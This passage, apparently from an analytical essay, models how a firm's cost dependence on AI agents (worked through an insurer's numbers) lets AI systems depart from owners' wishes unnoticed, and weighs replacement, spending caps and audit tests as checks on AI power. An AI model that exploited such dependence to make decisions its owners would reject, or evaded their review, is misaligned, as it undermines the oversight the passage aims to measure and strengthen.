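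Competition can make giving up AI agents cost a firm more than its shareholders gain from them. The insurer's agents save $10 million a year in wages and cost $2 million. Of the $8 million difference, $3 million goes to customers through lower premiums and $5 million to shareholders. Giving up the agents would still cost the insurer the full $8 million a year, because its competitors would keep their premiums low and it could not raise its own to recover the $3 million. If the clerks have left and hiring and training new ones would cost $20 million, the cost in the first year is $28 million. A board that cares only about that year's profit would rather tolerate bad decisions costing $27 million than take the work back.

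This kind of dependence lets AI systems depart from what their owners want, but only up to a point. The insurer would stop using a system whose bad decisions cost it $30 million a year, but only if it noticed the losses and traced them to the system, which becomes harder as fewer employees understand the work.

The costs fall if every company withdraws together. The insurer's competitors would then have higher costs too, premiums could rise again, and the yearly loss would return to $5 million. AI developers give the same reason for not stopping alone. Anthropic says that one developer could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company leads.

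An owner can also replace one AI system with another. This may be much cheaper than rehiring people, and the threat of replacement could give each developer a reason to behave well. But replacement does not reduce the total power of AI systems, because the new system takes over the old one's decisions.

There is only anecdotal evidence of how dependent companies have become on AI. One Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's report, had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything broke, they no longer had any idea what they had been doing. However, the companies that have curbed their AI spending evidently did not consider all of it indispensable. A company could test its dependence directly by switching off its agents in one department for a week each year and recording how much of the work its staff could still do.

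### Capping money inside a company

AI's role inside a company can grow without any AI system handling money. The share of work at Anthropic that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, and Anthropic describes that growth in terms of tasks and supervision, not money under Claude's control. Such growth does require somebody willing to pay the running costs.

A tighter money cap would barely affect agents that already have no authority to spend. It would still restrict those that buy stock or supplies, unless a manager readily approved their purchases. Limits on running costs would restrict agents more. Companies could compare the two limits by varying them separately across similar teams, along with the hours available for review. They would have to measure more than output, because a team's agents could make more decisions even while producing less. It would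 be useful to compare how often people overturn agents' decisions when they closely examine a random sample with how often they do so in ordinary work. A large difference would suggest that agents were making decisions that people would reject if they had time to examine them.

When AI work is profitable, the company buys more compute, so the AI system doesn't have to turn money into compute itself. In the earlier example where money was hardest to replace, purchases of k by humans on AI systems' behalf raised the ceiling on power to 2·(100 + k). If k starts at 100 and grows by 25 per cent a year, as the insurer's AI budget did, the ceiling rises from 400 to about 2,060 in ten years. But the company buys that compute for its own purposes, so k should include only the part whose use AI systems can steer. The size of that part depends on how much of the work people still check.
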